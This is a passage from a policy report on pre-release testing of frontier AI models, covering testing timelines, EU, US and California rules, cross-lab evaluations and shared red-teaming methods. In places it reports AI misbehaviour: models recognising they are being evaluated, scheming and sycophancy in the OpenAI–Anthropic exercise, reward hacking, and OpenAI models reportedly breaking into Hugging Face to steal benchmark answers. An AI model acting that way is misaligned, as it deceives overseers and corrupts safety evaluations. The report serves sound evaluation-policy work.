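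The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its main subjects are hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also has to protect American companies from foreign regulation it considers burdensome. This gives it some reason to play down risks in American models, though it also needs accurate results for national security.

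The center made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements continue under updated terms.

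Both institutes tested GPT-5's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry before its release in August 2025. According to OpenAI, the British institute had started attacking the company's protections against biological misuse that May, before GPT-5 or ChatGPT Agent came out. OpenAI used the findings to fix software and retrain classifiers. The American center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product was already public.

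The American center has since become less stable. ABC News reports that it lost one director within days of hiring them in April 2026 and the next within a few months. In August, a month after the joint assessment of Kimi K3, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its results. Its staff now report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials there. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

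Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Both could happen, but if the center doesn't publish its results, outsiders can't check whether they are still honest.

### How long testers had each model

Few developers publish how much time they give outsiders to test their models. The broadest list is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen drafted with Claude Opus 4.6 and then checked and corrected in part, so some entries may be wrong. The list covers only models with a published testing time, and those models may not be typical.

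The table gives a selection and separates how long testers had access to the model from how long they reported spending on tests. A dash means there is no clear figure. The last row comes from the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 and its release dates.

| Model | Tester | Access | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | From 9 days before release | 6 days |
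| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From 4 weeks before release | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | From 7 days before release | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | – | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | From at least 11 days before release | 8 days |
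| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | – | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Public version, from 11 days before the weights were due | Preliminary results after 7 days |

Testers can have access to a model for much longer than they spend testing it. In CAISI's week with Opus 4.5, the only recorded red-teaming time is "at least 2–3 days". The rest of the week has to cover setting up tools and writing up the findings. METR needs at least a week or two even for its routine measurement of time horizons, so a week is barely enough to repeat an existing test and leaves little time to design a new one.

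Companies can also count the same testing period differently. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to the model was two to three weeks. Both figures can be correct if METR's access was interrupted or ended before the release.

In the same survey, Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither company named its testers, so these longer periods are hard to interpret. Five weeks of testing by an experienced team could be very informative, but a few part-time consultants might achieve less in that time than METR did in three weeks.

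Testers' budgets matter as well as their time. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that cheap tests can underestimate how well a model hacks, because the result depends on how much computing the testers pay for. A tester with four weeks and a small computing budget might miss an ability that a better-funded team would find in one week.

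### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint. The testing window was shorter than that, according to miclchen.

In Apollo's preliminary tests, the model often wrote that it was probably being evaluated, so Apollo thought it would need substantial new experiments to learn much more. Apollo expected these to take "a significant amount of time", so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and released the model anyway.

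Apollo was probably right to decline, because a report that the model had passed the usual tests would have sounded more reassuring than the evidence justified. But a developer that can release a model without the assessment has little reason to give testers the extra weeks. The case also suggests that relying on a fixed set of tests is risky. As models get better at recognising tests, testers will probably need more time to build new ones, and they may not know how much until they have seen the model.

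### The 20-day standard in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives the clearest official figure for testing time. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are those that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

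METR's access to GPT-5 began exactly 20 weekdays before the release, so it would have met this standard if it continued until then. The three weeks of testing would have fallen about five working days short. AISI's 8 days with Opus 4.5 included only six weekdays, and its three working days with Opus 4.6 were less than a sixth of the recommended time.

The comparison is slightly unfair to some developers. AEF-1's figure is for substantially novel systems, and Opus 4.6 was an update to a model that AISI had tested less than three months earlier, so AISI could presumably reuse much of its work. That argument is much weaker for Apollo, which needed new experiments because its old ones no longer produced clear results.

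The Code covers training as well as release. METR translated its requirements into a sample policy for an imaginary developer, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In this version, the developer runs lighter tests at several points during development:

- each time the effective computing power behind the model doubles
- after each phase of post-training
- before more teams can use the model, or before it gets new tools
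- before the model runs important internal operations.

The developer does the full assessment before release and repeats it if the model or its use changes materially, and normally at least every six months for its most capable model on the market. METR chose these triggers as examples, and a developer could justify different ones. A policy like this would have required a test before Anthropic's staff or OpenAI's wider workforce started using a new model. Several of the failures in 2026 happened during such internal use.

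Developers who sign the Code must also use qualified, independent outside evaluators. They must give these evaluators enough time, information and computing power, and adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions without permission. This is stricter than the terms OpenAI offered in 2025, when it agreed to avoid keeping test data if technically feasible.

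A developer can skip the outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The first exception is sensible for small updates, but it depends on the developer's own judgement that an update is small. The second could become important because few organisations can do this work, and they might all be fully booked in a busy month.

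The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by METR, developers must do this continuously from the start of the main pre-training run. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers who breach these duties. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

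A three-day test is therefore not automatically illegal. The Commission would have to show that the developer's whole assessment was inadequate, and the developer could reply that its own staff had tested the model for months. The 20 days are more useful as a benchmark than as a strict rule. A company that signed the Code and gave testers three days should at least be able to explain why that was enough.

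### California's disclosure law and its bills on auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from internal use. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

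SB 53 does not require outside testing or set a minimum time for it. A developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider tested the model. But the law makes it riskier for developers to misstate or omit information, and it covers internal use, which most outside tests don't.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way to collect evidence before choosing stricter rules. Companies decide how to manage the risks because they have most of the expertise, and the state gets the means to check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report also concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluators, since disclosure achieves much less if nobody can verify it.

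Two bills introduced in California in 2025 tried to address this. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection from lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong commercial reason to invite outside testers. But they might have chosen the most lenient certifier, so the state would have had to supervise the certifiers closely.

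AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. This would have helped with conflicts of interest like those in the previous two sections, but it wouldn't have given auditors more time or better access.

### The American framework for testing hacking ability

The US federal government has focused on hacking. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day government review, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version cut this to 30 days after concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness.

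Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, helps to build a secret benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

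The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. In August a White House official said that the framework was ready by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The NSA's deputy director later said that the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

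The American period of 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, is similar in length to the European one, but it is a maximum while the European period is a minimum. The American tests cover only hacking, whereas a developer following the Code needs time to assess several kinds of risk.

The American system may not be fully voluntary in practice. The government had already imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that two weeks later OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Anthropic got approval for a limited release of its strongest model for cybersecurity. After this, a company would probably hesitate to refuse a test. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

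The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI, the larger of the two institutes, could lose early access to the American models that make up most of its work. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so any such restriction evidently has not stopped all sharing.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. The federation suggests adding federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would add time, but the federation considers the delay manageable. The proposal seems a good compromise for tests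 that have to stay secret.

### Whether longer testing is worth the delay

Developers have good reasons to dislike a long wait. They lose sales while a competitor's model is on the market, and their customers go without a better product. When a model is good at finding software flaws, a delay can also make people less safe, because defenders have to wait to use it. The American order worsens this problem by placing the government's 30 days before the release to trusted partners. The government could instead let a few defenders use the model during the tests.

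However, 20 days of testing do not have to delay a release by 20 days. Suppose that outside tests take W days and the developer provides a reasonably final checkpoint L days before it planned to release the model. The added delay is then:

W − L, or zero if L is larger than W

Twenty business days are usually 28 calendar days. Apollo got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 12 days before the release, so a full testing period would have added about 16 days. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced the model. If outside testers had started when the staff did, they could have had their 20 business days without any delay. They would have needed a few more days to repeat the important tests on the final version, because Anthropic kept training the model in the meantime.

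Much of the delay from longer testing therefore comes from starting late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the model was in broad internal use. A company that gives a model to most of its staff should usually be able to give it to a few vetted testers too, although it would then need to protect the unreleased model from theft in more places.

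A fixed testing period makes less sense for minor updates. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash 20 days apart. If each had needed 28 days of outside testing, the testers would still have been working on the first when the second came out. The exception in the European Code handles this reasonably well.

Continuous access is a promising alternative. Testers who work with a developer all year, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic, can prepare experiments on early checkpoints and adapt them when the model changes. With such access, Apollo might have had its new experiments ready before the final version of Opus 4.6 existed. Continuous access is probably better for questions such as whether a model is deceiving its developer, where testers often need to follow up on an odd result.

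But continuous access requires far more from both sides. The tester has to keep skilled people on one company's models for months, and an organisation of METR's size can't do that for every leading developer. Long contact may also make testers less willing to criticise people they see every week. And outsiders can't easily judge the quality of continuous access, whereas anyone can count the days between the first checkpoint and the release.

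The two approaches suit different testers. A few organisations could have continuous access to each major developer, while others get at least 20 business days with any substantially new model. Developers could start that period when their staff begin using the model and publish the dates in the system card. For the American center, finding enough testers may be harder than getting enough time, because its $10 million a year has to cover models from at least five companies.

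## Which testing methods carry over from one organisation to another

Government institutes, outside firms and developers often build separate tests for the same danger, although few people are qualified to do this work. These organisations could save a lot of effort by running one another's tests. They can reuse software and tasks with checkable answers fairly easily. Tests of how a model tends to behave are harder to reuse because they often contain assumptions about one company's models.

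### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to keep them from interrupting the tests. OpenAI left Claude's reasoning on in most cases.

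The public could already use all six models, so a bad result could not have delayed a release. When the companies published their findings in August, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.

The table gives the main results of OpenAI's tests.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Following the system prompt when a user pushes against it | Best results | o3 slightly behind, the others further behind |
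| Resisting jailbreaks | Slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weakest |
| Answering factual questions without web search | Refused up to 70% of the time, with few wrong answers | o3 and o4-mini answered far more often, with more right and more wrong answers |
| Scheming in 13 artificial situations | Sonnet 4 did well, Opus 4 worse | o3 did well, o4-mini worse |

Anthropic's tests relied more on long simulated conversations. An unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes 50 automated investigations per model, each lasting about 100 turns. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including ones about biological weapons. Every model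 sometimes flattered users too much, and some endorsed a user's delusions after initially pushing back.

o3 did better than Opus 4 on both Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's scheming tests. The agreement is decent evidence, because the companies built their tests separately and Anthropic had no reason to want this result.

OpenAI said the exercise had confirmed its research priorities and the value of reasoning models. The second conclusion is a little too simple, since o4-mini is also a reasoning model and did badly in both companies' tests. OpenAI also valued scenarios outside its usual focus, such as whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing, and thought that more standardised test software would make such exercises easier. Anthropic was not very worried about high-stakes sabotage by any of the models, but was somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery in all of them except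 o3. In remarks quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that no single team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

### Differences that came from unfamiliarity

Some of the differences came from the tests. OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, and an automatic grader scored the replies. After reading many of the apparent failures, staff concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

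In one of these cases, a landlord asked for a way to hide discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 listed only lawful criteria and said to apply them equally to everyone. The grader counted this as a failure, although it passed a similar reply from Sonnet 4 that began with a refusal. The grader made such mistakes with every model but more often with Claude, so a grader that works well enough on one company's models can be unfair to another's.

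The choice of prompts probably favoured Claude in another test. OpenAI's red-teamers had found conversations that made particular OpenAI models ignore their system prompts, and OpenAI replayed the same conversations to Claude. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers collect 100 prompts that the first model fails on, the second will fail on only about five of them. The second model would look far safer only because the testers hadn't searched for its weaknesses.

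Making conditions equal can also make a test less realistic. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude did not have. In a test where the model played a maths tutor who must not give away answers, OpenAI left this message out of the main comparison. With the message, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1, and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. A customer could have used this protection, so leaving it out made the comparison fairer but less representative of OpenAI's actual product.

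Anthropic had similar difficulties testing OpenAI's models. Most of its tests gave models tools through plain text, which OpenAI did not recommend and which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Some tests needed prefilling, where the tester writes part of the model's reply, but OpenAI did not offer this to outsiders. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, which could have introduced bias.

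These problems affect rankings much more than individual findings. If GPT-4.1 gives a simulated terrorist detailed help, OpenAI has something to fix even if another model got an easier test. Neither company intended an exact comparison, and the exercise was most useful as a search for failures that a model's own developer might have missed.

### Matching the harness to the claim

In its May 2026 playbook for outside testers, OpenAI explains why the same model can get different results from different testers. It asks them to decide what kind of claim they want to support before choosing a harness.

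Testers who make a claim about a model's capability should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably have. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed the record of earlier work but kept the important parts.

A harness used to test the strength of guardrails should match what a serious attacker would build. AISI's experts built a custom harness to attack GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards and found a universal jailbreak. If they had tried only simple prompts and failed, they could have concluded only that the guardrails resisted simple prompts. Testers can also underestimate guardrails by giving themselves a much larger budget than a real attacker would have.

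To compare models, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. They can use one harness for every model or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for coding agents. But Codex is OpenAI's own product, and other companies' models might do worse in it for the same reason that OpenAI's may have done worse with Anthropic's tools. A fixed set that includes each developer's preferred harness would be fairer, though more expensive.

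The token budget can affect a result as much as the harness does. In AISI's test on simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and results were still improving at the higher limit. Two institutes could run the same test on the same model with different budgets and disagree about how dangerous it is. OpenAI recommends describing a score as performance under a particular budget and, where possible, reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs about $1,000, which a determined criminal might well pay even though a 5% success rate sounds low.

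Organisations also need the same rule for cheating, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by more than half once reviewers excluded reward hacking.

The playbook leaves open which harness suits alignment evaluations, the main subject of the 2025 exercise. More freedom and longer tasks may bring out a model's full ability, but they also give it new ways to misbehave. A harness chosen for a capability test could therefore change the behaviour that an alignment test is meant to measure.

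### What other organisations actually use

The best-documented case of reuse is Inspect, AISI's free program for building and running tests. METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect from a program called Vivaria, so it no longer had to rely on separate software. It also expanded its set of tasks and retested models rather than assume that the old scores still held. Microsoft's PyRIT has also proved useful on another company's models, as Microsoft's red team used it to test GPT-5 for OpenAI.

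Anthropic released Petri, its tool for automated behavioural audits, in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, version 2.0 followed in January 2026 with 70 new scenarios, changes to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested, and results for more recent leading models. These results are good evidence that Petri runs on different models, but only weak evidence that other developers use it to decide whether to release a model.

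Even a public testing tool such as Petri may work best for the company that made it. In March 2026 Anthropic studied how easily people or programs could tell Petri's audits of coding agents from real use, and whether giving the investigator real resources from deployment made this harder. If it does, someone who only downloads Petri will get less convincing audits than a company that can add its own resources.

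Another of Anthropic's tests was easy to run elsewhere but hard to score. Anthropic gave twelve models from four developers situations in which two values conflict, such as deciding whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy city customers. There is no objectively correct answer, and each developer has its own rules for how its models should behave. The test can show that two models behave differently, but a developer has to decide which behaviour it wants before it can call either one a failure.

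Organisations also use each other's test tasks and questions. OpenAI took its jailbreak questions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark by outside researchers, and has used SecureBio's virology test as outside evidence. These cases are stronger evidence of reuse than a list of downloads because OpenAI included the results in its safety reports.

The evidence is weaker for shared guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, publishes reports on how its members approach testing and safeguards. These reports give companies common terms, but it is hard to tell from outside whether any member has changed a test because of them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a newer project, the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. One aim is to produce evidence that several organisations can reuse,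 so that a business building on a tested model would not have to repeat every test.

### What a dataset loses when it moves

Red-teaming datasets are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. They are easy to copy, but they rarely include all the reasoning behind the prompts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse such datasets. Ten had reused existing datasets, sometimes because little else was available and sometimes to allow a fair comparison with earlier papers.

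People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. One exception was a researcher who removed 100 copyright prompts from a popular benchmark after disagreeing with how its makers had labelled them. Some people filtered their data with OpenAI's or Meta's safety classifiers, which brought those companies' definitions of harm into the new dataset.

A test's definition of harm may not suit another country. One researcher could not decide whether a prompt about smoking cannabis was harmful, because the law in their home country differed from the law where the research took place. Another team built a dataset about social stigmas and kept the ones that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. A developer in Korea could run that test without technical trouble and still miss the prejudices that matter most to its users.

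Translating a test does not ensure that its results carry over to another language. One participant asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would harm their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one told the user not to worry, so testing in only one language would have revealed little about the other.

Whether a test carries over also depends on whether it uses single prompts or long conversations. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single prompts and replies, although several thought long conversations could reveal failures that a single prompt would not. If a company uses their datasets to test an assistant that talks to people for hours, it will test only the opening of each conversation.

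A dataset can also be smaller than it looks. Participants complained that many prompts in two widely used collections were rewordings of the same request. Suppose a dataset has 500 prompts, but these are really ten versions each of 50 requests, and a model responds the same way to every version. If its true failure rate is 10%, the typical chance error in the measured rate is:

- with 500 separate requests: √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.3 percentage points
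- with 50 separate requests: √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

A company that counted all 500 prompts as separate would be much too confident in a small difference between two models.

Most of the 22 participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so large developers, which have more money for experts, may handle these problems better. None of the participants had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming, whereas Microsoft's red team brings in specialists in subjects such as medicine.

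### Which methods transfer best

A method transfers well if a new tester can run it without knowing much about the original model, and can check the result without sharing the original tester's judgements. The table ranks the main methods from the earlier cases by these criteria, from easiest to hardest to transfer.

| Method | What a new tester can reuse | What the new tester has to supply |
|---|---|---|
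| Test software | Almost all of it | A suitable harness and settings for each model |
| Capability tasks with checkable answers | The tasks and scoring | A strong harness, enough budget and a check for leaked answers |
| Automated behavioural audits | The program and many scenarios | Realistic details and a grader checked on the new model |
| Red-teaming datasets | The prompts | Definitions of harm that fit its users, and new attacks on the new model |
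| Deployment simulation | The procedure | Recent conversations from a similar product |
| Tests of internal activity | The general approach | Access to the model's internals and new measurements |

Capability tasks are among the methods that carry over most easily, because a program can often check whether an agent found a software flaw, whoever made the agent. Each organisation still has to do some work to use them. Biology tasks are harder to transfer than hacking tasks because an expert may have to judge whether a laboratory plan would work.

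Deployment simulation is hard to carry over to another organisation, mainly because it relies on user conversations. OpenAI could publish every step of the method, but it could not give those conversations to a competitor. Tests of a model's internal activity do not transfer directly either. The patterns that accompany test awareness in one Claude model may look different in a model that another company trained, so researchers have to find them again.

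The least portable tests often give a developer its best evidence about its own model, so ranking low on portability does not make a method less valuable. Portable tests are more useful to outsiders who want to compare several models.

### Leaked answers and shared blind spots

The more organisations use a test, the more likely its questions or answers are to end up in training data. How this distorts the result depends on the kind of test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks honestly but has memorised the answers to a quarter of them. It will score:

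0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 100% = 70%

If prompts from a test of dangerous capabilities leak into a model's training data, the model can look more dangerous than it is, which may cause an unnecessary delay. Leaked jailbreak prompts can make a model look safer than it is. For example, if a model fails on 8% of jailbreak attempts but has been trained to refuse the quarter of the prompts that leaked, its measured failure rate falls to 0.75 × 8%, or 6%. Leaks are therefore a more serious problem for guardrail and alignment tests than for tests of dangerous capabilities.

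Keeping a test out of training data doesn't always stop a model from getting the answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so to steal the answers to the hacking benchmark they were taking. OpenAI's playbook recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking before a model starts a task whether it can already reproduce details of it. Private tasks make it harder for others to repeat a result, but organisations could share the software and scoring rules while each keeps its own questions private.

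Shared methods can also lead every developer to miss the same flaws. Suppose three developers' models have the same flaw, and each developer's test has a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three developers use the same test, the chance could be as high as 20%. Real tests are never fully independent, since their makers read the same papers and hire from the same small field. Separate tests also have this advantage only if a developer that finds the flaw tells the others.

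Prefilling, in which testers insert or edit a model's earlier replies, may be a blind spot of this kind. Many alignment tests, jailbreak tests and studies of how to control AI systems rely on it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, investigates whether models can tell when this has been done. If a model can tell and changes its behaviour, all these tests become less reliable at once, even if the testers have never worked together.

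It would be a mistake for every developer to replace its own tests with one standard set. A small common set would make comparisons easier, and testers could replace its questions regularly, but they would still need to spend a good part of their time on tests that nobody else uses.

### The proposed standards body

Three of the largest developers may soon have an organisation that could set common requirements. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards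 body*, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to call their AI safety group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the group aims to start in late 2026 or early 2027, initially without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest account of its planned work, says it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether it should also test models itself, which might duplicate the work of the American government's center.

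Accrediting auditors and setting rules for reports would avoid most of the problems with shared tests. For example, the accrediting body could require every report to state the harness, the budget and how cheating was treated, while leaving testers free to choose their own tasks. Readers could then tell whether two results were comparable. A single compulsory benchmark would be easier to enforce, but developers would have a strong reason to train for it.

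The body's membership is a bigger weakness. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and that some people fear the standards could shut out competitors. Standards written by three companies that mostly sell closed models might also fit open-weight models badly, because open-weight models need tests of what they can do after someone retrains them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

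Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Rubio-Licht, argues that outside testing alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Developers would also have to fix what testers find, and someone would need to know when a model had failed. A voluntary body could require both of its members, but a company that disliked a result might be able to leave.

Elon Musk has proposed a more direct approach, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies would test one another's models before release. This would extend the 2025 exercise to more companies and schedule it early enough that a bad result could stop a launch. It would also let competitors see unreleased products and give them a reason to exaggerate the products' faults. The 2025 exercise did not reveal any unreleased products because it covered only publicly available models.
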